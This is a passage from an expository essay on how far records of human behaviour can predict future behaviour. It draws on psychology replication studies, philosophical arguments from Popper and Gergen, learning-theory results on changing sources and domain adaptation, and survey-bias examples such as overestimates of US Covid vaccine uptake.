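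The broken-leg example does not show that people should often overrule formulas. Suppose that in 10,000 evenings the professor has a broken leg on ten and stays at home each time, and goes out on 90% of the other 9,990. A forecaster who always predicts that the professor will go out will be right 8,991 times, or 89.9%. One who makes an exception only on the ten evenings with a broken leg will be right 9,001 times, or 90.0%.

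Suppose a third, less careful forecaster sees a special reason to predict "stays at home" on 500 evenings, including the ten with a broken leg. On the other 490 the reason is irrelevant, so the professor goes out on 441 of them. This forecaster gains ten correct answers from the broken legs and 49 from lucky guesses but loses 441, and accuracy falls to 86.1%. Making an exception improves accuracy only if the special fact makes the usual act less likely than not. Accounting for rare facts of that kind adds little to overall accuracy, even when missing one would be a serious mistake.

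*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies of health and behaviour, compared forecasts by human judges, many of them clinicians, with forecasts by a formula or another fixed procedure. The fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. By one way of counting, they did substantially better in 63 studies, the judges did substantially better in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. The procedures were also more accurate than the more experienced judges. Judges did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, even though an interview might reveal a broken leg.

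Human judges therefore don't seem to recognise exceptional facts reliably enough to make up for their false alarms and inconsistency. The meta-analysis compared overall accuracy and did not count how often a judge spotted such a fact, so it does not show that these facts are rare or unimportant. It also does not show that a formula will remain more accurate than judges after people's behaviour changes, because most of the comparisons concerned settled kinds of decision, such as diagnosis or predicting success at college, where past cases are a fair guide.

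### How much behaviour follows the situation

If situations never recurred in the respects that matter, people would behave no more consistently in situations that seem alike than in any others. Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010) tested this in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency* with 202 students at the University of California, Riverside. On each of four visits to the laboratory, students described what they had been doing at a set time the day before, such as taking an exam or playing softball. They then sorted 81 statements about the situation into nine piles, from least to most characteristic, and did the same with 67 statements about their behaviour.

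The researchers compared these profiles by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Two behaviour profiles from the same student correlated at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.23 for all possible pairs of profiles. The average for all pairs is above zero because some behaviour, such as sabotage, is rare for everyone. Students also tended to return to similar situations. The correlation between two situations from the same student was 0.33, compared with 0.20 for all pairs.

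Students whose four situations were more alike also behaved more consistently (r = 0.66). The same pattern appeared within individuals, as 87% of the students behaved more similarly in pairs of situations that they described as more similar. The other 13% showed the opposite pattern, though with only six pairs per student, some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

The correlation of 0.66 is probably too high, because the same student described both the situation and the behaviour in one sitting. Sherman and colleagues therefore had outsiders rate each situation from the student's short written description, and the correlation fell to 0.33. The students' own ratings of their situations accounted for about 44% of the variance in consistency, and the outsiders' ratings for about 11%. Once the students' ratings were in the analysis, the outsiders' ratings added almost nothing.

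The lower figure matters more for prediction, because a lender or a self-driving car can observe the situation only from outside. *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior* (Sherman, 2011) describes an experiment by Michael Furr and David Funder in which students sat on a couch with a stranger of the opposite sex for five minutes, on two occasions. The occasions were identical as far as an observer could record, but the students who saw them as different behaved less consistently.

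Sherman also reports that the 810 situations fell into seven broad kinds. Social occasions made up about 36% and classes 19%, followed by studying alone, recreation, getting ready for something, paid work and unpleasant events. A student's week evidently consists mostly of familiar kinds of situation. However, about a third of the situations came from student life, which may be more regular than other lives. The method also relied on a fixed list of 81 characteristics, so it could not detect a new kind of situation whose distinguishing characteristics were not on the list.

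Other studies show that consistency depends on whether researchers look at single acts or averages. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, but each person's average tended to be very stable. Shaw, Taylor and colleagues, in *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age*, used logs of 28,692 days of smartphone use from 780 people rather than self-reports. App use on two days matched significantly better when both days came from the same person. Such regularity helps predict what someone usually does, but it leaves much uncertainty about their next act.

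### The same experiment on different people

Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, kept the situation nearly fixed and changed the people. They repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and each sample took part in about half of the experiments. Only 15 of the 28 findings held up by the usual statistical standard. The typical effect was also much smaller than in the original study, with a median of 0.15 instead of 0.60. (These figures are in units of d, the difference between two experimental groups divided by the spread of individual scores.)

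Klein and colleagues used tau (τ), the standard deviation of an effect's true size across samples, to measure how much each effect varied. If an effect averages 0.50 and τ is 0.10, the true effect is between 0.30 and 0.70 in about 95% of samples. Only one of the 28 effects had a τ above 0.20, and eight others had a τ of about 0.10. The size of an effect depended more on the experiment than on who took part.

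The stability of effects from place to place counts against a common excuse for failed replications. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* says that researchers can no longer easily dismiss a failure in Topeka, Kansas, on the grounds that the original study took place in Toledo, Ohio. But part of this stability is trivial, because an effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't vary between places. Eleven of the 28 effects varied by more than chance would explain, and most of those were among the largest effects.

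Even when an effect is stable across settings, the rate of behaviour may differ. If a warning sign raises the share of pedestrians who give way from 60% to 70% in one city and from 30% to 40% in another, its effect is ten points in both, but a forecast carried over from the first city to the second would be 30 points too high. *Many Labs 2* mostly concerns effects like the ten-point difference, whereas a system that predicts behaviour usually has to predict the rate itself.

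The samples were also less varied than the number of countries suggests. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, point out that 39% of the participants were in the United States and that the samples came from universities and an online labour market. On a scale of cultural distance from the United States that reaches about 0.3 worldwide, 91% of the samples scored below 0.15. The original analysis divided countries into two groups, placing Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the project had little power to detect cultural differences. When they reanalysed the data with better measures of culture, the conclusions changed little, but the reanalysis could not include people who were never sampled. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025),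 in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, acknowledge the same limitation in their own low estimates of variation between populations, which also rest mainly on Western samples.

One of the 28 experiments illustrates Goodman's point about relevant respects. It tested what people associate with living in the north or south of a city. The original study compared the United States with Hong Kong, and Klein and colleagues extended it to many other countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect wealth to lie in the same compass direction everywhere. If people associate the north with wealth because the rich live there, asking the same question where the rich live in another part of the city puts people in a different situation.

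Linden and Hönekopp (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective*, found that effects varied more when the situation varied too. The standard deviation of the true effect across studies (τ) averaged 0.09 in 57 sets of close replications, where many laboratories followed one procedure. It averaged 0.33 in 150 meta-analyses, which combine studies of one question that often differ in their tasks, measures and participants. With an average effect of 0.45, a τ of 0.33 puts the true effect between −0.20 and 1.10 in 95% of studies, so a new version of the experiment could produce anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to a very large one. The meta-analyses had larger effects, which vary more, but τ was still 0.27 after a correction for this.

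Linden and Hönekopp then checked whether researchers could explain the variation. They grouped the studies in each of 22 large meta-analyses by the strongest explanatory factor that the meta-analysis offered. Average τ was 0.33 within the groups, compared with 0.37 before the grouping, a difference small enough to be chance. Behaviour in these experiments was fairly regular when the procedure stayed the same, but when the procedure changed, psychologists usually could not say which of the changes mattered. This is a serious difficulty for anyone deciding whether a new situation is similar enough to the recorded ones. However, not knowing which similarities matter does not prove that none do.

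### New knowledge and new kinds of action

None of these measurements tests the claim that people invent new kinds of action. Karl Popper gave the classic argument for it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the future course of history. He defended the second premise by pointing out that someone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it. He held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

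Popper argued against the belief that history as a whole follows laws of development, which he attributed to Marx among others. An essay on Mises Wire mentions the possible reply that Marx described tendencies and did not make unconditional predictions. Popper's argument rules out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge can influence them. He wrote that economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

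That qualification limits what Popper's argument implies for behavioural prediction. Nobody could have foreseen from a record made in 1990 how people would behave around driverless cars. But the argument doesn't apply to a forecast of how many people will cross a street next Tuesday, unless a new discovery affects that street before then. Once people start to act in a new way, their actions leave records like any others. The argument shows that there is a limit to how far ahead behaviour can be forecast, but it doesn't establish where that limit lies.

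The social psychologist Kenneth Gergen argued in *Social Psychology As History* (1973) that theories of social behaviour mainly describe the period in which psychologists write them, partly because people's acquired dispositions change as culture changes. He cited research showing that the variables that predicted who became an activist early in the Vietnam War differed from those that predicted it later.

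Publishing a theory can also change the behaviour it describes. Someone who has read that bystanders seldom help when other people are present may decide to help. Gergen thought that psychological theories contain implicit advice about how to behave, and that knowing a pattern frees people to depart from it. He also thought that people who value their freedom and individuality resist being predictable. A prediction system's forecast can likewise change the behaviour it predicts when people respond to it.

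Barry Schlenker replied in *Social Psychology and Science* (1974) that Gergen had looked for stability at the wrong level. He argued that specific findings, such as the predictors of activism, should be expected to vary with circumstances, and that more abstract theories should explain the variation. His candidates for lasting regularities included the principles of social exchange and people's habit of judging themselves by comparison with others. Melvin Manis similarly suggested in *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"* (1975) that the processes behind social behaviour may be fairly stable while the contents they work on vary endlessly. He also thought that Gergen had relied too much on people's wish to show that they are free.

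Gergen and his allies answered that regularities this abstract have no predictive value. We can know that people compare themselves with others without being able to predict whom they will compare themselves with or what they will do next. Gergen (1976), in *Social Psychology, Science And History*, added that social life is complex enough to support almost any proposed regularity. If theorists rescue a theory by adding a new condition each time it fails, the theory eventually becomes impossible to test.

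This leaves scientists who want permanent laws with a difficult choice, since the specific findings may not last and the lasting ones may be too vague to use. The builders of a system that predicts behaviour have an easier task, because they can retrain it and do not need a pattern to last for ever. Gergen's 1973 paper allowed for patterns that last only for a time when it placed social phenomena on a continuum of durability, from those that history changes quickly to those that remain fairly stable.

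Even so, retraining involves a delay. A lender who makes one-year loans learns how this year's borrowers behaved only when the year is over. The newest complete record describes people who borrowed a year ago, while the forecast concerns people who will be repaying over the next twelve months. The pattern has to hold for about two years, however often the lender retrains the model. A pedestrian's response to a car can be recorded within seconds, so a company that records crossings every day could notice within weeks that people had stopped waiting for driverless cars.

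## What can be proved about learning from a changing source

Mathematicians have worked out what a forecaster can learn from a changing source, and some of their theorems assume nothing about the source. The theorems cannot show how people behave, but they do identify the properties of a source that make learning impossible, which do not include non-ergodicity.

### Changing laws, separate histories and paths not taken

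In *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, Li (2026) distinguishes three difficulties that are easy to confuse. A source is non-stationary if its laws change over time. It is non-ergodic if averages over one history can differ from averages over all possible histories. It is path-dependent if earlier actions affect what a learner can observe later.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it for ever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. To an observer who has seen no tosses, the chance of heads is 50% on every toss, and the probability of any sequence of results is the same whenever the sequence starts, so the process is stationary. It is also non-ergodic, because the share of heads in each history settles at either 90% or 10%, while the average over all histories is 50%.

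This process is easy to predict. Each head multiplies the odds that it is the 90% coin by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Guessing from the majority picks the right coin 97.2% of the time after three tosses (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1) and 99.1% after five. Anyone who knows which coin it is can predict 90% of the remaining tosses correctly. A fair coin is ergodic, but nobody can predict more than half of its tosses in the long run. Ergodicity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the next event.

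The rate of heads is easier to predict for the fair coin than for the chosen coin. A thousand tosses of the fair coin will give close to 500 heads, whereas a thousand tosses of the chosen coin will give about 900 or about 100, and nobody knows which before the first toss. The pedestrians who always or never give way are like the chosen coin, since one earlier crossing by the same person reveals which type they are.

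A source can be predictable even if its probability law changes. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time by day and 10% by night, its law changes twice a day, but a forecaster who knows the pattern and the time can predict 90% of tosses correctly. Change makes prediction harder when it follows no pattern the forecaster can learn from the record.

In Li's example of path dependence, two situations turn out the same if an agent waits and differently if it acts, so an agent that always waits will never find out that they differ. Likewise, a lender who refuses everyone from one district has no record of whether they would have repaid. More years of lending to the usual customers will not supply that record, so the lender would have to make some loans in that district to find out.

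In *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition*, Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2013) proved that the two-coin result extends to any stationary source with finitely many possible outcomes. Their forecaster starts with probabilities for the possible processes and updates them by Bayes's rule as outcomes arrive. In all but a vanishing share of periods, the forecasts for the next period become nearly as good as if the forecaster had known from the start which ergodic process (which coin, in the example) was producing the outcomes. Forecasts made with that knowledge can still be poor, as they are for a fair coin.

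A source can keep producing new situations for ever and still be predictable nearly all the time. Al-Najjar and Shmaya imagine a country where war breaks out with probability ½ in each period. In peacetime the economy is good or bad depending on how long the peace has lasted, but nobody knows in advance which lengths of peace bring which result. Whenever peace lasts longer than it ever has before, the forecaster has no relevant experience and can only guess about the economy. This never stops happening, but it becomes rare. The longest peace in a million periods will last about 20 periods, so the forecaster will have had to guess only about 20 times.

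The theorem assumes that forecasts have no effect on the process, so it does not cover performative prediction. It also applies only to forecasts a limited number of periods ahead.

### How large the error can be in a new setting

A forecaster with records from one street and a system to run on another needs to know how much worse the forecasts could get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit. For any rule h chosen from a given class of rules,

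error of h in the new setting ≤ error of h in the old setting + ½d + λ.

Here d is a distance between the two settings. To find ½d, take any two rules in the class, compare how often they disagree in each setting, and look for the pair with the largest gap. The other quantity, λ, belongs to the single rule that does best in both settings together, and is the sum of its two error rates. (When the forecaster estimates d from samples, the limit also includes an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

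In the pedestrian example, suppose that the rules can depend only on whether it is dark. "Everyone gives way" and "people give way only by day" disagree on night crossings, which make up 20% of the old record and 50% of crossings on the new street, so ½d is 0.30. "Everyone gives way" is wrong for 16% of crossings in the old record. If only the mix of day and night has changed, it is wrong for 25% of crossings on the new street and has the lowest combined error of the possible rules, so λ = 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. The limit on its error on the new street is then 0.16 + 0.30 + 0.41 = 0.87, while its true error there is 0.25.

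A guarantee of at most 87% error is nearly useless. The limit is loose here because λ counts the error caused by the unpredictability of individual pedestrians once for each street. The limit is more useful when a single rule does well in both places. Suppose that a spam filter errs on 3% of one user's mail, that ½d is 0.05, and that some filter would err on only 2% of each user's mail, so λ is at most 0.04. The first filter can then err on at most 3 + 5 + 4 = 12% of the new user's mail.

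The forecaster can measure two of these quantities before using the system. The old error can be calculated from the old record, and measuring the distance requires descriptions of situations in the new setting but not records of what people did there. Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating the distance by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the distance. But λ depends on how people act in the new setting, so the forecaster cannot estimate it without records of their behaviour there. If people on the new street follow different rules from people on the old one, that difference affects λ, and the forecaster cannot see it in advance.

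*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method can do without λ unless it has some outcomes from the new setting or makes further assumptions. It considers three conditions: people behave the same way in each kind of situation (covariate shift), the distance is small, and λ is small. A small distance and a small λ together are enough for learning, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

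The proof uses a construction like this one. The old record contains only cars travelling at odd-numbered speeds, and every pedestrian gave way to them. On the new street all cars travel at even-numbered speeds. The distance between the two sets of speeds is tiny, because they look almost the same under any rule that depends on whether a car is faster or slower than some limit. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no speed occurs in both places. But the record is compatible with a world where everyone gives way at even speeds and with one where nobody does. A forecaster receives identical data in both worlds, so the share of crossings it gets right in one is the share it gets wrong in the other. The forecaster is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

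No one believes that pedestrians treat 30 and 31 kilometres an hour as opposites, but we rule that out using general knowledge of people, which the record of odd speeds cannot supply. The theorem is a formal version of Nelson Goodman's point that someone has to decide which respects matter when judging similarity.

The same paper shows that reweighting can do harm. In one of its examples, reweighting the old cases to match the new mix cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing. In another, the forecaster's data look the same, but people behave differently in the new setting, and reweighting raises the error from almost nothing to nearly 100%. Even when behaviour has not changed, reweighting needs recorded cases of each kind. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* proves that the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible situations grows,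 even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, however, most of those cases can be descriptions of new situations with no outcomes recorded, which are often much cheaper to collect.

Considerably more can be proved with a few outcomes from the new setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed rules trained on a weighted mixture of many old cases and a few new ones. With the best weights, their guarantee is never worse than the guarantee from using the new cases alone or from counting all cases equally. The impossibility results are therefore a reason to watch people briefly in the new setting before relying on the old record. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that learning across settings clearly works in practice for animals, humans and machines, and that the situation is not "all-or-nothing".

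### Forecasting with no assumption about the source

Some methods have guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who has studied the method. The standard example is the exponential-weights method, a relative of the weighted majority algorithm that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994.

The forecaster starts with a list of N rules, such as "people give way only by day" or "people will do what they did yesterday", and gives each a weight of 1. In each round, it forecasts the weighted average of the rules' predictions. Once the outcome is known, each rule gets a loss between 0 and 1, for example the gap between its predicted probability and the outcome. The forecaster then multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how quickly a rule's weight falls as its losses add up.

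With 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, the best setting is η ≈ 0.061. A completely wrong prediction then reduces a rule's weight by about 6%, and a rule that has made 100 more such mistakes than another has about 0.2% of the other's weight.

The guarantee follows from tracking the total weight, which starts at N. If the forecaster's loss in a round is ℓ, the total after that round is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was before. After T rounds it is still at least the weight of the best rule, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that rule's total loss. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

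L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

where L is the forecaster's total loss. For 100 rules and 10,000 rounds the right-hand side is about 76 + 76 = 152. The forecaster's average loss therefore exceeds that of the best single rule by at most about 0.015.

This argument does not assume stationarity, ergodicity or any distribution. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, use the same kind of comparison for outcomes that may depend on the learner's own past predictions. But the guarantee is only relative to the best rule on the list, which may itself be poor. For a fair coin, every rule has an average loss of about 0.5, so the method guarantees an average loss of at most about 0.515.

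A single change in the source can make every fixed rule predict poorly. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 5,000 tosses and 10% of the time for the next 5,000. "Always heads" and "always tails" are each wrong on half of the tosses, although someone who noticed the switch could be wrong on only a tenth. *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) therefore compares the learner with the best rule at each moment, a stricter standard that can be met only if there is some limit on how the source changes.

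The paper measures change by adding up the differences between the source's distributions at consecutive steps. The coin that switches once from 90% to 10% adds 0.8 to this total, as does a rate that slides by 0.0001 per case over 8,000 cases.

### How fast data age

A slow drift of this kind shows how long old data stay useful. Suppose the share of pedestrians who give way drifts in one direction by 0.01 percentage points with each crossing, and a company estimates the current share by averaging the last n crossings.

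The average has two sources of error. Chance contributes up to about 0.5/√n. The age of the crossings contributes about 0.00005n, because they are about n/2 steps old on average and the share has moved by 0.0001 per step. *BECON* (2026), a study of learning agents whose goals and budgets drift, proves similarly that the error from age is at most (n + 1)/2 times the largest possible drift per step.

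| Crossings averaged | Error from chance (points) | Error from age (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 292 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 25.0 | 25.7 |

The total is smallest near n = 292, at about 4.4 percentage points. Old crossings become less useful gradually, and any window between 200 and 400 crossings keeps the total below 4.6 points. Beyond that, adding older data makes the estimate worse. An average of the last 5,000 crossings is much less accurate than an average of the last 25.

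More data do help if they are recent. If the share changes at the same daily rate but the company records ten times as many crossings a day, the drift per crossing falls to 0.00001. The best window grows to about 1,360 crossings, and the error falls to about 2.0 points. In general, the smallest achievable error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) finds the same cube root for a harder problem, in which the learner must track a changing rule that sorts cases by a weighted sum of their features.

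Delay in receiving outcomes is harder to overcome. If each outcome arrives 1,000 cases late, as it might for a lender, the drift in this example adds ten points to the error from using old data, whatever the window size.

A learner that never discards anything also becomes slow to react. Each new case moves an average of k cases by at most 1/k, so after 100,000 cases a new one hardly changes the average. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) similarly finds that a learner trained on its whole history changes less and less, while one with a sliding window stays responsive.

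But discarding old data is a mistake if earlier conditions return. A window of 292 crossings in July contains nothing about icy pavements. Li points out that a stored record can be worth keeping even when it affects no current prediction, because deleting it can make a later correction impossible.

### Which sources a learner can learn from

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017), the computer scientist Steve Hanneke asks more generally when learning is possible at all. Any process may generate the situations, but a fixed, unknown rule determines the response to each one, without noise. Learning succeeds if the long-run error rate approaches zero whatever that rule is.

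Hanneke found the exact condition under which a learner can succeed from a fixed record. However all possible situations are sorted into an infinite list of kinds, the long-run share of future cases that belong to kinds missing from the first n cases must approach zero as n grows. If this fails for even one way of sorting, no learner can succeed.

Every stationary process meets this condition, whether or not it is ergodic, and so do some processes with no stable frequencies. In one of Hanneke's examples, only two situations occur, and they alternate in blocks, each three times as long as the one before. The first situation's share of cases so far keeps swinging between about a third or less and about two-thirds or more, so there is no fixed proportion for a sample to match. A learner who has seen each situation once still knows the response to both.

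A learner that keeps seeing outcomes can cope with more change than one limited to a fixed record. Suppose that one kind of situation fills a block of cases, then a new kind replaces it for good, and each block is twice as long as the last. Any fixed record eventually becomes useless, because all later situations are of kinds it does not contain. But a learner that keeps updating needs only one outcome from each new kind, and it meets only about 20 kinds in the first million cases. *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) proves that such a learner can succeed exactly when the number of kinds encountered grows more slowly than the number of cases, however the situations are sorted into kinds.

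Blanchard also found one simple method that succeeds whenever any method can. It predicts that people will do what they did in the most similar past situation, but deletes each past case after using it for two predictions. This prevents a few misleading cases from causing endless mistakes.

This gives a precise form to the claim that every situation is new. If new kinds of situation keep making up a fixed share of cases, no learner can bring its error toward zero for every possible rule. But it can still be right most of the time. If a tenth of crossings are always of a new kind and the rest are of familiar kinds, a learner who remembers the familiar ones can be right at least nine times in ten.

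A source does not have to repeat itself exactly for a model to learn from it. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies chaotic systems, whose paths never pass through the same point twice. A model can learn how such a system moves from one step to the next, but small errors grow exponentially, and distant forecasts become essentially random. If errors grow tenfold each week, making the model's starting point a thousand times more precise extends its useful forecasts by only three weeks. The theory assumes ergodic, deterministic and fully observed systems, so it illustrates the difference between near and distant forecasts but does not show how far ahead anyone can predict people.

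Assumptions about how people respond can make up for novelty in the situations. Suppose pedestrians give way whenever a car's speed is above some unknown limit. Hanneke and Wang proved that for rules of this type, and for any class of rules that is limited in a certain technical sense, every process has some method that can learn from it, however new the situations are, though different processes may need different methods.

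All these results assume a limit on how bad a single error can be. In *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022) proved that without such a limit, learning is possible only if the number of distinct situations is finite, in which case memorising them is enough. Real losses are finite, but the result helps explain why a rare combination, such as Landgrebe and Smith's birds and ball, matters more for a driverless car than for a forecast of how many people will cross.

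### What follows for the claim that sampling is impossible

Exponential weights and Hanneke's alternating blocks show that prediction does not require the kind of distribution that Landgrebe and Smith think sampling needs. A forecaster can also give a range of probabilities, such as "between 30% and 60%", instead of a single one. De Cooman and De Bock (2021) study such forecasts in *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise*. A range is adequate for a sequence if no permitted betting strategy could exploit it to become infinitely rich. De Cooman and De Bock show that a fixed range can describe a source whose probabilities change, but the forecast is less precise. They also prove that for some sequences a range is adequate but every more precise computable forecast is inadequate. A planner might still find the range good enough for such a source.

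Records of a source can therefore be representative even if the source is non-ergodic or always changing. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right about a particular kind of behaviour if new kinds of situation never become rarer in the respects that matter, or if people's responses change too fast for any window of recent data to be representative, and no theorem rules out either possibility for human beings.

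Hanneke proved that when the number of possible situations is infinite, no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process is learnable. Trusting a record and declaring all such records useless therefore both require an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

Most of these guarantees also describe the long run and give no date by which the error becomes acceptable. It is useful for a lender or a car maker to know how often unfamiliar cases occur, how fast the rates drift and how soon outcomes arrive. They can measure these for one kind of behaviour over a stated period, and the results may be quite different for loan repayments and conversation.

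## Who and what the records leave out

Most records of behaviour cover only the people who answered a survey, used a service or came before a court, and only the facts that someone chose to write down. The resulting error usually goes unnoticed because nobody knows the true figure. Covid vaccination in the United States in 2021 was an exception, because health authorities counted the doses while several large surveys asked people whether they had received one.

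### Three surveys and an official count

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the count of first vaccine doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Facebook ran the largest survey with Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. The Census Bureau ran the second largest, and the news site Axios ran the smallest with the polling company Ipsos.

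| Survey | Answers per round | How it reached people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | Invitations in the Facebook news feed | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | Text messages and emails to households | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | A standing panel recruited by post | 4.2 |

The Facebook survey was the largest and the least accurate, and its published margin of error was far smaller than its actual error. The official figure fell within the Axios-Ipsos survey's margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook estimate in April 2021 was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The official count may also be wrong, but a 10% error in it would explain less than half of the 17-point gap between it and the Facebook estimate.

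The Facebook survey did poorly partly because it could reach only active Facebook users. Its organisers corrected for age, gender and state, but not for education or race. Even after these corrections, people without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. This matters because vaccination rose with education. In a Household Pulse round from March, 67% of people with a postgraduate degree reported a first dose, compared with 39% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

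The Facebook survey's error came mainly from recruitment rather than poor correction. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, much as Facebook did, and it overestimated vaccination by two points. The Facebook survey from the same period was 11 points too high. Ipsos invites people from a list of postal addresses and gives a tablet to those who have no internet at home. Only 21 people in that round belonged to this offline group, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point.

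The two big surveys were not much better for comparisons over time or between states. Their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to at least ten in May, so they overstated how fast vaccination was spreading. Their ranking of the states barely agreed with the official one in March, although it agreed much better by May.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys against a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59 and found a typical error of 9.8 points, with most surveys too high. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the international version of the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while a survey about a tenth of its size was 14 points too high. Being small does not make a survey accurate, though. Bradley and colleagues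 checked three more small or medium-sized American surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out why size helps so little. The formula in Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a recorded average into three parts:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that the record covers, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between being in the record and giving a particular answer. ρ is zero if vaccinated and unvaccinated people are equally likely to take part.

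Suppose that 250,000 of 255 million adults answer a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split, so σ is 0.5. The share recorded is about 0.00098, and the square root of the ratio of unrecorded to recorded adults is about 31.9. If the correlation between being recorded and answering yes is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 31.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.08, or eight percentage points. A random sample of the same size would typically be off by a tenth of a percentage point. A random sample of only about 39 people would typically be off by eight.

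A correlation of 0.005 can describe a large difference in who responds. In this example, 58% of respondents are vaccinated, compared with 50% of all adults. The respondents include 145,000 of the 127.5 million vaccinated adults and 105,000 of the 127.5 million unvaccinated adults, or about 114 and 82 per 100,000. Vaccinated adults are therefore 38% more likely to respond. The correlation is tiny only because very few people in either group respond.

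Under the formula, the error shrinks as the record grows if ρ stays the same, but ρ can rise. If the organisers recruit another 250,000 people in the same way, vaccinated people will still be 38% more likely to answer, and the result will still be 58%, because ρ rises just enough to cancel the benefit of the extra data. Meanwhile the usual margin of error, which allows only for chance, gets smaller. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In one very large set of survey answers about the 2016 presidential election, the bias made the data no more informative than a random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size.

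Large records can still be the better choice if they cover most of the population. Meng compares a survey of 1% of the population, of whom 60% respond, with a self-reported administrative dataset that covers 80%. The error in each estimate is proportional to the square root of the ratio of people missing to people recorded, which is about 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the dataset. It is also proportional to the correlation between being recorded and the value being measured. The dataset is therefore more accurate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. A tax register that includes nearly everyone can be accurate despite much more bias in who is missing than an app used by 1% of the population.

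### What reweighting can repair

A badly skewed record can still give a good estimate. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues asked users of the Xbox games console how they would vote in the 2012 American presidential election for *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. They collected 750,148 answers from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

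The researchers divided voters into 176,256 cells, each a combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Many cells contained few respondents or none, so a statistical model estimated support for Barack Obama in each cell partly from similar cells. The researchers then weighted each cell by its share of the electorate, which they took from interviews with 101,638 voters leaving the polls in 2008. On the day before the election, their estimate of Obama's share differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. The average error for states was 2.5 points.

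The sample had coverage even though it was far from representative of the electorate. Only 7% of the respondents were women, but that was still about 24,000 women.

The method also works only if the people who answer are like a random draw from everyone in their cell. A 25-year-old Democratic man in Ohio who answers polls on an Xbox must be about as likely to vote for Obama as one who does not own an Xbox. This was plausible in 2012 because Wang and colleagues had asked about party and past vote, which largely determine how Americans vote. Once those are known, owning a games console probably makes little difference to how someone votes. Finer cells make the condition easier to meet but leave fewer people in each, which is why the researchers needed the model.

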